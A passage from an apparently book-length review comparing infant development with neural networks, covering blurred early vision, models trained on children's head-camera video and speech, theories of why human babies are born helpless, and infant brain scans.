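Each weight in a pathway grows in proportion to the other, so a weak pathway grows slowly. If the first eye is blurred, the second eye's pathway grows and removes most of the error. When the first eye clears, its weights are small and little error remains to drive their growth. The two eyes therefore compete even without the fixed total that the Hebbian model of Hubel and Wiesel's kittens needed. With a single layer, a pathway's growth would not depend on its own strength, so the first eye could catch up much sooner.

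Language models behave differently. In 2024 Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues trained small models on one language and then a second. Starting the second language late did the models no particular harm, and they forgot the first once training on it stopped, which human adults rarely do. The models behaved more like people only when the researchers made the weights harder to change partway through training. The study tested late second languages, though, whereas the deaf adults who struggled most with sign language had lacked an early first language.

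So a critical period can arise without any of the molecules that close it in mice and rats. Those molecules still matter, since experimenters can reopen an animal's critical period by removing them. The comparison with kittens is also looser than the similar curves suggest. Achille and colleagues compared their results with those from kittens with one eye closed, but their network had only one input, so degrading it is more like closing both eyes. Children born with cataracts have different sensitive periods for acuity, motion and faces, and the network's overall score can't show such differences. The researchers say they are not proposing the network as a model of the brain.

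### Whether blurred sight helps

Early blur may harm a network, but every baby starts with blurred sight. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues proposed that this blur is useful. A small patch of a blurred face contains too little detail to identify anyone, so the brain has to combine information over a wide area. A child who starts with sharper sight could rely on local details and might never learn to use the whole face. This could explain why people who gain sight years late have lasting trouble recognising faces.

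Researchers trained convolutional networks on faces, using strong blur to simulate a newborn's acuity. Networks that saw blurred faces first and sharp ones later recognised faces over the widest range of blur. Their first layers also combined information over larger areas of the image than those of networks trained only on sharp faces.

The evidence from children is less convincing. A child treated after several years may begin with better acuity than a newborn. But babies treated for cataracts in their first months begin with a newborn's acuity, so they get a blurred start. They still grow up poor at judging the spacing of facial features. Blur may help only in the first weeks, or the harm may come from having no patterned vision before treatment.

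The evidence from networks is also mixed. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) argues that starting with blurred images leaves a network stuck in a poor solution that no small change can improve. In 2021 Hojin Jang and Frank Tong found that networks trained on blurred and then clear faces could still recognise blurred faces well, but networks trained the same way on objects lost the ability to recognise blurred objects. Early blur may therefore help with faces but not explain why adults can also recognise blurred objects.

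These results conflict less than they seem to, because Achille's group measured accuracy on sharp photographs, while Vogelsang's group wanted a network that could handle blur as well. How the blur ends may also matter. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* reduced the blur gradually, using the same collection of small photographs as Achille's group, and found little loss of accuracy on clear images. Errors on distorted images fell by up to 8.3 per cent with these photographs and by up to 4.4 per cent with a set of larger ones.

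### Copying an infant's visual diet

Newborns also see little colour. In 2024 Marin Vogelsang, Sinha and colleagues reported that children who had gained sight late recognised coloured pictures well but did much worse with grey versions, while children with normal sight did about as well with either. Networks trained on grey images before coloured ones performed better when colours changed than networks trained on colour throughout. In 2023 Omisa Jinsi, Margaret Henderson and Michael Tarr found that starting with blurred images helped a network to learn categories, but only if the images were grey.

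The order may matter less than having some images without colour. Pandey and colleagues found that their transformers did not learn shape from adults' head-camera video unless the researchers randomly altered or removed the colours. They did this throughout training, not just at the start. A filter that left colour only in the central one or two degrees of the image, roughly imitating the human retina, worked as well. Sou Yoshihara and colleagues reported in 2023 that mixing blurred and sharp images made networks better at handling blur, but gave them only a slightly stronger preference for shape over texture, well short of a human's.

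Lu and colleagues changed acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour together, following measurements from birth to adulthood. Their network relied on shape more than any other reported at the time, and handled distorted images better than networks with standard training. Contrast sensitivity contributed most to this. If that is right, earlier experiments may have focused too much on blur.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, presented in May 2026, trained networks with a combination of blur, missing colour and smooth changes over time. Every version of this training made object recognition more robust across ten benchmarks. The networks also responded to an image of a visual cliff somewhat as infants do. Networks given this infant-like training and then standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given only standard training, including when both learned from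 infants' head-camera video.

Other experiments changed the order of the images but not the images themselves. In 2023 Saber Sheybani and colleagues trained networks on the Indiana infants' recordings, divided by age. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* reports that they compared the natural order with reversed and disrupted ones, then tested how well the networks recognised actions and objects. Starting with the youngest infants' video gave the best results, which the researchers attribute to its slow, simple scenes. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* also reports that training in the natural order improves later recognition. But reversing the order also changes what comes last. Networks tend to forget earlier material, so one trained in reverse may do badly because it ended with the youngest infants' video.

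### What children recognise by the age of four

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested how well children recognise things after this early experience. They showed pictures to 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the child then pointed to one of 16 categories. Some pictures had up to 35 per cent of their pixels turned black or white, and others were smeared out of shape.

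The youngest children, aged four to six, made more errors than adults even on undistorted pictures, but distortion reduced both groups' scores by about the same proportion. The children's errors were concentrated in certain categories. They recognised only 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, for example, compared with 97 per cent for adults, but were nearly as good as adults with cars and aeroplanes. They seem to have had fewer categories than adults rather than a weaker kind of vision.

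The children also relied on shape. When they were shown the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, they usually chose the cat. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 88 per cent matched the shape in the youngest group, and up to 97 per cent did in older groups. The standard networks tested for comparison relied much more on texture.

Huber and colleagues compared the amounts of data by estimating how many times children had fixed their eyes on something, which was about 779 million times for children of 13 to 15. The only network of similar robustness for its amount of input had processed about 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. Networks with about as much input as the youngest children were 15 to 30 per cent less robust. By another way of counting, however, a network trained on 14 million photographs was about as efficient as a child of six or seven. All these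 counts give a glance at the same kitchen the same weight as a new photograph, so they probably exaggerate how varied a child's experience has been.

The study can't show how much of this ability depends on the first few months, because even a four-year-old has had years of practice. Its contrast between children and networks is also partly out of date. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a very large vision transformer chose shape 87 per cent of the time, close to the rate for the youngest children. Another Google group got 99 per cent by using an image generator, Imagen, as a classifier. A preference for shape no longer separates children from the best networks. However, both systems learned from far more pictures than the 1.5 million Lu and colleagues used.

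## Machines trained on children's own recordings

The networks that come closest to children in relying on shape were trained on huge collections of pictures. Since 2020, researchers have also trained networks almost entirely on recordings of children's daily lives, to find out how much a network can learn from a child's experience.

### What a success or a failure would prove

Some psychologists think that babies must be born with knowledge of objects, people and space, or with a sense of what words are likely to mean, because learning would otherwise be too hard. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) asked how much of children's early knowledge a fairly general learner could acquire without being given any such knowledge at the start. If such a learner acquires an ability from one child's recordings alone, the recordings must have contained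 enough information, and a child would not need special inborn knowledge to do the same. The child might still have such knowledge, and might learn in a quite different way.

We learn less from a machine's failure than from its success, because the machine may be a poor learner, the recordings may leave out something the child had, or the ability may require inborn knowledge. The SAYCam recordings cover only about 2 per cent of three children's waking hours, so it is usually hard to tell which explanation is right. A success can also mislead if the researchers supplied something besides the recordings, such as labels, clean transcripts or hundreds of repetitions.

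### Vision from one child's video

Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained networks on SAYCam video without labels. A simple classifier could then use the networks' descriptions of the images to tell apart common things in the child's surroundings.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained separate networks on each of the three children's recordings. Most were vision transformers, which start with few assumptions about space. The most successful training method taught a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same frame. After this training, the researchers froze the network and, in most of their nine tests, trained one extra layer on labelled pictures to produce the answers. The tests included naming objects, recognising places and marking out the objects in a scene. The table gives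 each network's average score as a percentage of the same design's score after training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs from the web.

| Training material | Average score (ImageNet = 100) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.6 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Adults' head-camera video, 200 hours | 65.6 |
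| Short clips from YouTube, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |

The standard errors are mostly 6 to 8 points, so the differences between the children mean little. Training on 194 hours of one child's video, only about 18 days of waking time, raised a network's score from 19 to 70. Adding the other two children's video made almost no difference.

The networks were weakest at recognising an object against a new background. They tended to respond to the whole scene, and maps of the areas a network relied on in a picture often extended beyond the object into its surroundings. Networks trained on small samples of ImageNet had the same weakness, so the cause may be too few backgrounds in training rather than anything peculiar to a child's view. Orhan and Lake also trained networks to complete a picture from its top half. A network trained on one child's video could usually continue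 an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it could not complete a dog's legs convincingly.

These results are good evidence that a child's view contains enough information for a general learner to develop useful visual features. They are weaker evidence about recognition itself, because the extra layer was trained on labelled pictures, sometimes very many. The training method also relies on the assumption that a cropped or recoloured picture still shows the same thing.

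*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* imitated the eye more closely by hiding the parts of each video that would fall in a child's two blind spots or outside central vision, and training a network to fill them in. This worked about as well as hiding parts at random. Classifiers built on either network were right about 57 to 59 per cent of the time on 26 kinds of thing from the child's surroundings, compared with 73 per cent for those built on networks trained on altered copies of still frames.

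### Matching words to what the camera saw

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn what words refer to. They trained the small model that O'Doherty described on 61 hours of video from child S, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. The video supplied 600,000 frames and transcripts of about 225,000 words.

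Their model has two parts. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, *v*, and the other turns an utterance into a list of the same length, *u*, by averaging the lists for its words. Training takes a batch of *N* frames with the utterances that people spoke at the time, and adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ *e*^(*v*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*v*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ/τ) ]

together with a matching loss in which frames and utterances swap places. This is much like the loss for the virtual chicks, except that a frame's partner is now an utterance and not the next frame. Suppose that a frame's similarity to its own utterance is 0.3 and its similarity to three others is 0.1. If τ is 0.07, the fraction in square brackets is about 0.85, whereas it would be 0.25 if all four were equally similar.

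No single pair shows which thing in the picture a word refers to. But if people say "ball" in many different scenes, the ball is what those scenes have in common, so the model gradually assigns similar numbers to the word and the ball's appearance. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the child's video, one of which showed what the word named. The model chose the frame whose numbers were most similar to the word's. Over 22 words, including "car", "crib" and "stairs", it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, which had learned from far more pictures and captions, scored 66.7 per cent.

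In two control tests, the model's score fell to 26.7 per cent when the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, and to 38.0 per cent when they left the visual part untrained. The model therefore needed both the pairing of words with sights and some earlier learning, also from this child's video, about what things look like.

Its mistakes also reflected the recordings. The model did badly on "hand" because people mostly said it when the child was playing with sand, so the model came to associate the word with sand.

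A harder test used photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background, similar to the pictures that psychologists show babies. The model scored 34.7 per cent. It chose correctly more than half the time for 16 of the 64 words, and did better than guessing for another 42. Some of these words were rare in the recordings. "Kayak" and "pizza" occurred only three times each, compared with 481 times for "ball".

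Vong and colleagues conclude that simple association is enough for a child to start learning words, and that special constraints on word meaning are not essential. That seems right for common nouns that name things often in view. The conclusion doesn't extend to verbs or to words for things a camera can't record, and it leaves open whether children learn this way. The model was also trained on transcripts, which already marked the boundaries between words.

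### Three children, and one pass through the data

The result might have depended on something unusual about child S. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used speech-recognition software to transcribe all of SAYCam, which gave them 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as before. They trained separate models on each child's recordings and tested each model on 41 words, using frames from the same child's video. The best models scored 51 per cent for child S, 49 for child Y and 43 for child A. After watching some of the videos, they suspect that child A's model did worse because the parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view.

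They also dealt with a weakness in the original test, whose frames came from the same set of videos as the training frames. A model trained only on other videos of child S scored 57.1 per cent on the 22 words. Training on all of that child's recordings, about 3.5 times as much data as in the first study, raised the score only to 63.2 per cent. More elaborate ways of processing the utterances did not help.

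Another objection is that the original model went through its data up to 400 times in shuffled order, whereas a child lives through each day once. Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that this undermines any conclusion about children. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on child S's video in the order it was recorded. With no way to revisit earlier material, the original method scored 27.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. Their own model, which stored past frames and utterances and mixed them with new ones, scored 43.4 per cent. The original method scored 57.3 per cent when trained on shuffled data with hundreds of repeats.

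The objection is partly right, since this kind of model learns almost nothing from a single pass without any memory. Children do remember things, and the sleeping brain seems to replay some of the day's events. But the store in this experiment could hold exact copies of up to 60 per cent of the video, which no child's memory does. When the store could hold only 12 per cent, the model's best score fell from 45.0 to 38.5 per cent.

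### Near chance on a broader test

Lin and colleagues, who used an alignment score to show how loosely speech matches sight in infant video, also trained models on four kinds of material and compared what they learned. One model design matches pictures with words, as CLIP does, and the other writes descriptions of pictures, as the open model LLaVA does. They trained every part of each model from scratch, on the same amount of material, and tested the models on about 3,700 questions covering nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. Guessing would get half of these right.

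After training on BabyView, the matching design scored 53.6 per cent and the describing design 50.5. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent after training on captioned photographs. These were small experimental models. Ready-made versions of CLIP and LLaVA, trained on vast amounts of web data, scored 79 and 93 per cent on the same test.

Lin and colleagues then gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. The matching design's score fell from 66.5 per cent to 65.9 with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6 with half wrong, 61.2 with three-quarters wrong and 48.8 with all of them wrong. This shows that poor matching between words and pictures is enough to ruin learning. But with only a quarter of the captions right, the design still did much better than on infant video, so infant video must be difficult for other reasons too, such as its blurred, cluttered and repetitive pictures.

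The near-chance score seems to contradict Vong and colleagues, but the tests are different. We can put them on a rough common scale by supposing that a model either knows a word or guesses. If *s* is its score and *c* is the score from guessing, the share of words it knows is

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The table applies this to the tests of single words.

| Training | Test pictures | Score | From guessing | Words known |
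| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One child, 61 hours (Vong) | Frames from the same child's video | 61.6% | 25% | 49% |
| One child, 61 hours (Vong) | Objects on a white background | 34.7% | 25% | 13% |
| BabyView, 863 hours (Lin) | Realistic and cartoon pictures | 53.4% | 50% | 7% |
| Captioned photographs (Lin) | Realistic and cartoon pictures | 68.8% | 50% | 38% |

On this scale, the two studies mostly agree. A model trained on infant video does fairly well with common words and familiar surroundings, but poorly with new pictures. Lin's test was also harder because it deliberately included rare words.

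### Better eyes, better word learning

Frank and colleagues separated learning to see from learning words. They used 2,441 hours of English-language BabyView recordings from 48 children to train models to match words to video frames, while keeping the visual part of each model fixed. The visual part had already learned from the BabyView video alone in some models, and from about 1.7 billion pictures from the web in others.

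The best model with web-trained vision scored 81.6 per cent on a four-picture test of 60 common objects, which by the formula above means it knew about three-quarters of the words. Models whose vision was trained on the children's video did better than guessing but far worse than this, however much data they had. The test used stock photographs, which might have given the web-trained networks an advantage, but they also did better on a second test that Frank and colleagues made from frames of BabyView itself.

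The children's speech therefore contains enough information for a learner to match many nouns to things, provided that the learner can already see well. This does not fully support the sufficiency argument, because no child looks at 1.7 billion photographs first, and how a child learns to see that well remains to be explained.

Most of what the models learned came from a small part of the speech. When Frank and colleagues trained their best model only on the roughly 10 per cent of utterances that a commercial AI model judged to refer to something visible, its score rose to 88.8 per cent. When they trained it on the rest instead, the score collapsed. Nobody filters speech for a child in this way, but toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, and those who respond most to such cues tend to learn words faster.

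The number of children recorded mattered much less. A model trained on video from one child did about as well as a model trained on the same amount of video from many children.

The models and children learned at different paces. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than any of these models, yet they recognise few of the words in the test. Their knowledge then grows very fast in the second year. The models begin to learn from small amounts of data and then improve more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's memory, attention and understanding of other people may be improving at the same time, which would speed up their learning. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48 per cent, partly because many of the words were not in its training data.

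### Predicting the next moment

Models that learn about motion and depth have done much better with infant video. The most successful is the Zero-shot World Model, described in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026). "Zero-shot" means that the model can do a task without being given any examples of it.

The model's training uses pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame is divided into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole of the first frame and a random tenth of the patches from the second, and has to predict the rest of the second. If *f*₂ is the real second frame and *f̂*₂ the prediction, training reduces

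*L* = average of ‖*f*₂ − *f̂*₂‖²

which is the squared difference between them, pixel by pixel. The first frame shows what everything looks like, but not how it is about to move. The few patches from the second frame are too sparse to show what things look like, but they do reveal how the camera and the objects have moved. To predict well, the network has to combine the two.

The researchers can then extract information from the trained network by changing its input slightly. For example, to find which parts of a picture belong to a cup, they shift one patch of the cup a little to one side in the second frame. The network predicts that the rest of the cup moves too, while the table stays still. They then compare this prediction with one made without the shift to identify the pixels that moved, which make up the cup.

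The researchers use similar comparisons to track points and judge depth. They follow a point from one frame to the next by altering the picture at that point and seeing where the prediction changes. For depth, they give the network the left-eye and right-eye views of a scene as if they were successive frames, since nearer things shift more between the two.

Aw and colleagues trained the model on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children. More than 90 per cent of the time, it correctly identified which of two points was further away. On a set of real videos, it followed moving points about as well as systems that had learned from labelled examples. It marked out objects about as well as some systems trained on labelled photographs, though not as well as the best one. It also scored close to 100 per cent in most categories of a test that required it to predict what would happen when a hand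 moved one or two objects, for instance by pulling away an object that was supporting another. This last test was lenient, because a prediction counted as right if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. Even so, another well-known type of video model trained on the same recordings often failed it.

The researchers next trained the model on only the 132 hours recorded by one child between 9 and 30 months old, which is about 12 days of waking time. The results were similar on most tasks. They were also similar when the model was trained on this video just once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes to a day. Bowers's objection to repeated cycling is therefore weak here.

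This is the strongest case so far of a learner acquiring several abilities from one child's view, but the designers supplied more than a blank network. They chose to show all of one frame and little of the other, and versions that hid both frames equally did substantially worse. They also wrote the procedures for nudging and comparing. When they simply matched the trained network's descriptions of different patches, it did no better than other good self-supervised models. Aw and colleagues accept that this is a kind of nativism. On their account, a baby might inherit the equivalent of the network's design and these procedures, and learn everything about actual objects from experience. If so, the results are evidence against the idea that babies need detailed inborn knowledge of objects, but they don't rule out inborn machinery for learning about them.

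The tests also left out some of what babies know. They did not cover object permanence, and the model can't keep track of an object that has gone out of sight because it processes only two frames at a time. Newly hatched chicks already search for hidden objects. The model also learns no words, and the main tests did not measure whether it predicts that heavy things are harder to move.

### Learning the sounds of words day by day

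Raviv and colleagues trained eight models on speech alone, using the First 1,000 Days recordings. Each model learned from the speech recorded near a different child.

The first part of the model divides sound into 20-millisecond steps and learns to sort them into 512 types. The second part learns to predict which type comes next. The researchers count a word as learned once the model has confidently predicted its sounds 15 separate times. Neither part begins with any knowledge of English sounds or words.

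Each model received its child's speech one day at a time. At the end of each day, it replayed a sample of speech from that day and earlier ones, mostly recent and equal in amount to the day's speech, and it did this 24 to 39 times. The researchers compare this to the way the brain replays events during sleep. The model for one child, whom they call Coral, struggled to learn words when it had no more than about five exposures in total.

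By about 15 months, Coral's model could distinguish 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. Each month, parents filled in a checklist of the words their child understood. Raviv and colleagues compared the checklists with the models' progress on 649 of the words. On average, the models reached each stage of vocabulary within 22 days of the child.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Raviv and colleagues used each child's word record to set the amount of replay, how often the model updated its weights and when its word learning sped up. They based one of these settings on the age at which the child understood 50 words, and another on the age at which the child understood half the list, so the models were almost certain to reach those points at about the right time. How steeply vocabulary grew is a fairer test because the researchers didn't fit it directly, and the models matched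 the children only partly on that measure. The parents also stopped recording comprehension at 16 months, so the later part of each child's curve is an extrapolation.

The models were trained on synthetic speech instead of the real recordings. Household speech is noisy and people talk over each other, so the researchers used a voice generator to turn the transcripts back into speech, in eight clear female voices. This removed the noise, the overlaps and the natural melody of speech, but kept any errors the transcription software had made. A baby has the harder task of picking out words from noisy household speech.

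"Learned" also means something different for the model and the child. A parent ticks "spoon" when the child seems to know what a spoon is. The model only predicts which sounds are likely to follow the start of the word, and was given no information about spoons. Raviv and colleagues have shown that a general learner can find the sounds and many of the words of English in clean speech of the kind one child hears, if it can go over that speech many times. They have not shown that it can learn what any of the words mean.

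They also trained Coral's model on less speech. With 10 per cent of the usual daily amount, it learned none of the words on the list by 24 months, and with 30 per cent it learned only 80. These results don't show that a child who hears little speech will learn no words. The model's word learning speeds up only after a set number of updates, and less speech means fewer updates. Unless the researchers adjusted this schedule, it may explain part of the failure.

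### Why motion and depth come more easily than words

A network can learn something about motion from almost every pair of frames, and the second frame always provides the correct answer. It has far fewer chances to learn what words mean. Only about 10 to 16 per cent of utterances refer to something in view, and these are spread over hundreds of words. Child S's recordings contained "ball" about eight times an hour, and "kayak" once in 20 hours.

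The rules are also more uniform. The parts of a cup move together in every home, so what a network learns from one object applies to nearly all others. But nothing about a cup's appearance suggests the word "cup", so a learner has to pick up the link between each word and its object separately.

Word learning probably also depends on seeing objects as separate things. Networks trained on infant video by the usual methods tend to confuse an object with its background, and Frank's results show how much a better visual system helps. The Zero-shot World Model can mark out objects after learning from the same kind of video, so it might give word-learning models this missing ability. Aw and colleagues leave combining the two for future work. If the combined model learned nouns without any pictures from the web, that would be much better evidence that a child's input is sufficient for learning them.

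The order is the same in babies, who perceive depth months before they say their first words. But the comparison between the models is not quite fair, because the Zero-shot World Model used a hand-written procedure for each visual task, while the word-learning models had only a general rule for matching pictures to speech.

### What passive video leaves out

A model trained on recordings cannot act to learn more, whereas a toddler unsure what "cup" means can pick one up and see what an adult says. The camera does not record how the cup feels or how heavy it is, and a still frame does not show where the speaker was looking or pointing a moment earlier. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing, the effects of actions and references to recent or coming events among the information future models should use.

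The recordings contain some benefits of the child's own activity. When a toddler brings an object close to its face, the object fills the frame while a parent names it. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model's success depends partly on the child's actions, attention and social engagement. The result therefore shows what a passive learner can get from an active child's view, which may be more than it could get from a camera on a pram.

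Giving a model a body would not solve the problem by itself, since the networks that controlled a virtual chick learned less than those that only watched. A responsive adult may matter more, as seemed to be the case for the American babies learning Mandarin sounds. A network trained on a child's recordings is much like the babies who only watched films, except that the speakers in its recordings were responding to the child.

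## Why babies are born helpless, and whether helplessness is like pretraining

For the first few months a baby can do little more than watch, which is all a network trained on a child's recordings can do. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, argue that this helplessness has a purpose, and that babies use these months much as engineers use pretraining. Their proposal competes with older explanations, most of which start from the idea that humans are born too early.

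### The pelvis and the mother's energy

In the 1940s the Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann argued that human babies spend their first year outside the womb in a stage of development that other apes go through inside it, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. On this view, a human pregnancy would have to last about 21 months to produce a baby as developed as a newborn chimpanzee.

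In 1960 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed an explanation for why babies are born helpless, which he called the obstetrical dilemma. Upright walking seems to favour a narrow pelvis, but a large-headed baby needs a wide birth canal. Washburn thought that natural selection had made birth earlier, while the head is still small enough to pass. The usual evidence is that a human newborn's brain is only 28 per cent the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates, according to *Take it to the limit*.

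Human pregnancy, however, lasts about as long as expected for a primate of our size, and newborns' brains and bodies are as large as expected or larger. Even *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, which defends the pelvic explanation, accepts both points. It is also unclear whether wider hips make walking harder. In experiments described in *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties*, women walked as efficiently as men despite their slightly wider pelvises, though the paper suggests testing women in late pregnancy too.

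Even if a tight birth canal did not shorten pregnancy, it could still limit the size of a baby's head. In *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation*, Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024) trace this limit back to the australopithecines, early human relatives who walked upright but had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Nobody knows for certain how large their newborns' heads were.

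In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues suggested that the mother's energy supply sets the limit instead. In *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain* (2016), Dunsworth explains that a woman's body can sustain only a limited rate of energy use for months at a time. The mother is close to that rate late in pregnancy, while the fetus needs more energy every week, so birth comes just before its needs exceed what she can supply. Chimpanzees provide some support for this idea. Their newborns' brains are about 40 per cent of adult size, the lowest share of any primate except humans, but their heads pass through the birth canal with room to spare, so something other than the pelvis must limit how large their brains grow before birth.

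But a mother who breastfeeds usually spends at least as much energy on her baby after birth as in late pregnancy, so giving birth may not reduce the demand on her. *Take it to the limit* leaves open which of the two explanations is right. Both could be right if pregnancy ends shortly before either limit would apply.

### Helpless babies and clever parents

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, suggest that humans became intelligent partly because their babies are helpless. Babies who will grow large brains have to be born early, which makes them helpless. Only intelligent parents can keep such babies alive, and intelligent parents need large brains, so their babies have to be born even earlier.

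Their model begins with the growth of the head. If *R* is its radius in adulthood, then *x* months after conception its radius in centimetres is

*g*(*x*) = *R* · *e*^(−37.1 · *e*^(−0.42*x*))

A baby born *T* months after conception has the following chances of surviving birth and then childhood:

*P*(birth) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*g*(*T*) − 5.48))

*P*(childhood) = *e*^(−0.4*M*/*I*)

Here 5.48 centimetres is a typical newborn's head radius, *M* is the number of months from birth until the head is almost full size, and *I* is the parents' intelligence. If intelligence simply equals adult head radius, these formulas give the following chances of reaching adulthood:

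| Adult head radius | Born at 9 months | Born at 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 cm | 36% | 69% |
| 8.4 cm (typical human) | 52% | 6% |

In a species born at 9 months, a larger head is an advantage, which in turn makes early birth better. Small-headed animals do best when born late.

The model's numbers are not realistic, since a child in it matures about 20 months after conception. Piantadosi and Kidd wanted to show only that such a spiral is possible. In their simulations, the spiral began only in populations that already had fairly large brains and early births, so something else must have brought our ancestors to that point.

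They also compared groups of primates and found that later weaning went with higher scores on tests of intelligence. The link mostly held after they allowed for other measures, such as brain size. But Dunsworth points out that humans in traditional societies wean at two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of our size. She adds that nobody has tested whether clever parents keep more babies alive. Brain size may not be the only reason human babies need so much care. A young monkey can cling to its mother with its feet, but our ancestors had lost grasping feet by 3.6 million years ago, so mothers had to carry their babies.

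### How mature a newborn's brain is

All these accounts rely on the small share of brain growth that humans complete before birth. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, compared 140 mammal species and found that this share is misleading. It has fallen faster in the human line than in any other they studied, but mainly because adults' brains grew, not because newborns' brains shrank. Among primates, the share is also a poor guide to how developed the brain is at birth.

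A better measure comes from the Translating Time project, which matched 271 developmental events across 18 mammals, such as the formation of particular nerve cells and the first steps. The events happen in much the same order in every species, so each event has a score from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. Gómez-Robles and colleagues estimate that humans are born at a score of 0.695, and chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at 0.728 to 0.756.

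The scores can be turned into time. Cusack and colleagues give the rate at which the logarithm of age rises with the score, which is 3.72 for humans. Counting birth as 270 days after conception, a human reaches score *s* at an age of

*t* = 270 · *e*^(3.72(*s* − 0.695)) days.

At 0.742, the middle of the apes' range, *t* is about 322 days. Gómez-Robles and colleagues get 321 days, or 10.7 months. By this measure, humans are born about seven weeks earlier than expected for an ape. Portmann put the gap at a year, and the share of adult brain size reached at birth would suggest seven months.

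Few events in brain development have moved from before birth to after it during human evolution. Gómez-Robles and colleagues looked at 215 events and found 13 whose timing relative to birth changed. Nearly all were the start of myelination (the growth of insulation around nerve fibres) in some part of the brain. They note that this small change may have had large effects.

How humans compare with other mammals is less clear. Cusack and colleagues describe human birth as relatively late in brain development. But *Infant action and cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023) uses the same scale and puts birth at a similar point in humans, cats and rats, and later in macaques. Both agree that human newborns are not exceptional.

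Newborn chimpanzees are also more like human babies than their later agility suggests. In one set of tests, captive chimpanzees in their first month differed from human babies on only one of 25 traits, muscle tone. The large differences in sitting, standing and climbing come later.

### Scans of awake infants

A brain can be well developed for its age and still do very little. Functional MRI, which uses blood flow to track brain activity, can show what an infant's brain responds to, but the infant has to keep still. Most large studies have therefore scanned babies who were asleep or sedated. Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017) developed ways to scan awake babies while they looked at faces, scenes and other things (*Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*).

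O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, did this on a much larger scale. They obtained usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds, and scanned 17 adults for comparison. The babies saw three pictures of each of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, trees and shopping trolleys. Each picture grew larger, as if approaching, to hold their attention.

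If the brain distinguishes categories, two different cats should produce more similar patterns of activity than a cat and a tree. But two cats also tend to have similar colours and outlines, so the researchers controlled for colour, size and two measures of shape. Even then, the two-month-olds' patterns in the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things, reflected the categories. The patterns also separated animals from everything else. Their correlation with a perfect separation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

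The signal at two months was very faint, and the researchers could measure it only by combining data from many babies. The study therefore shows that categories are present in the group's responses, but not how well any one baby could tell a cat from a bird. Babies don't show by where they look that they distinguish animals from other things until about ten months.

Scalp recordings give later dates. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) tested 45 infants and found reliable responses to faces only at four to six months, and to limbs and places at six to eight months. This study and the one by O’Doherty and colleagues may have measured different areas. Yan and colleagues used electrodes over the side of the brain, and O’Doherty and colleagues found no sign of categories in an area there even at nine months.

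O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with neural networks, and found that networks trained on pictures, with or without labels, matched the infants' responses better than an untrained network did. This suggests that the infant brain responds to features a network could learn from experience, but it doesn't show that infants learned them that way. Because the infants had only two months of blurred sight, the researchers doubt that experience explains everything, and suggest that the cortex may begin with some ability to separate categories. If so, evolution has done part of what pretraining does for a machine.

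### The pretraining proposal

Cusack is also the senior researcher on the scanning study. In the 2024 proposal, he and his colleagues compare a baby's early learning to the training of a foundation model, a large pretrained network that engineers can adapt to many tasks. Pretraining shapes the part of the network that turns input into a compact description, or representation. Engineers can later connect that part to another that names things or chooses actions.

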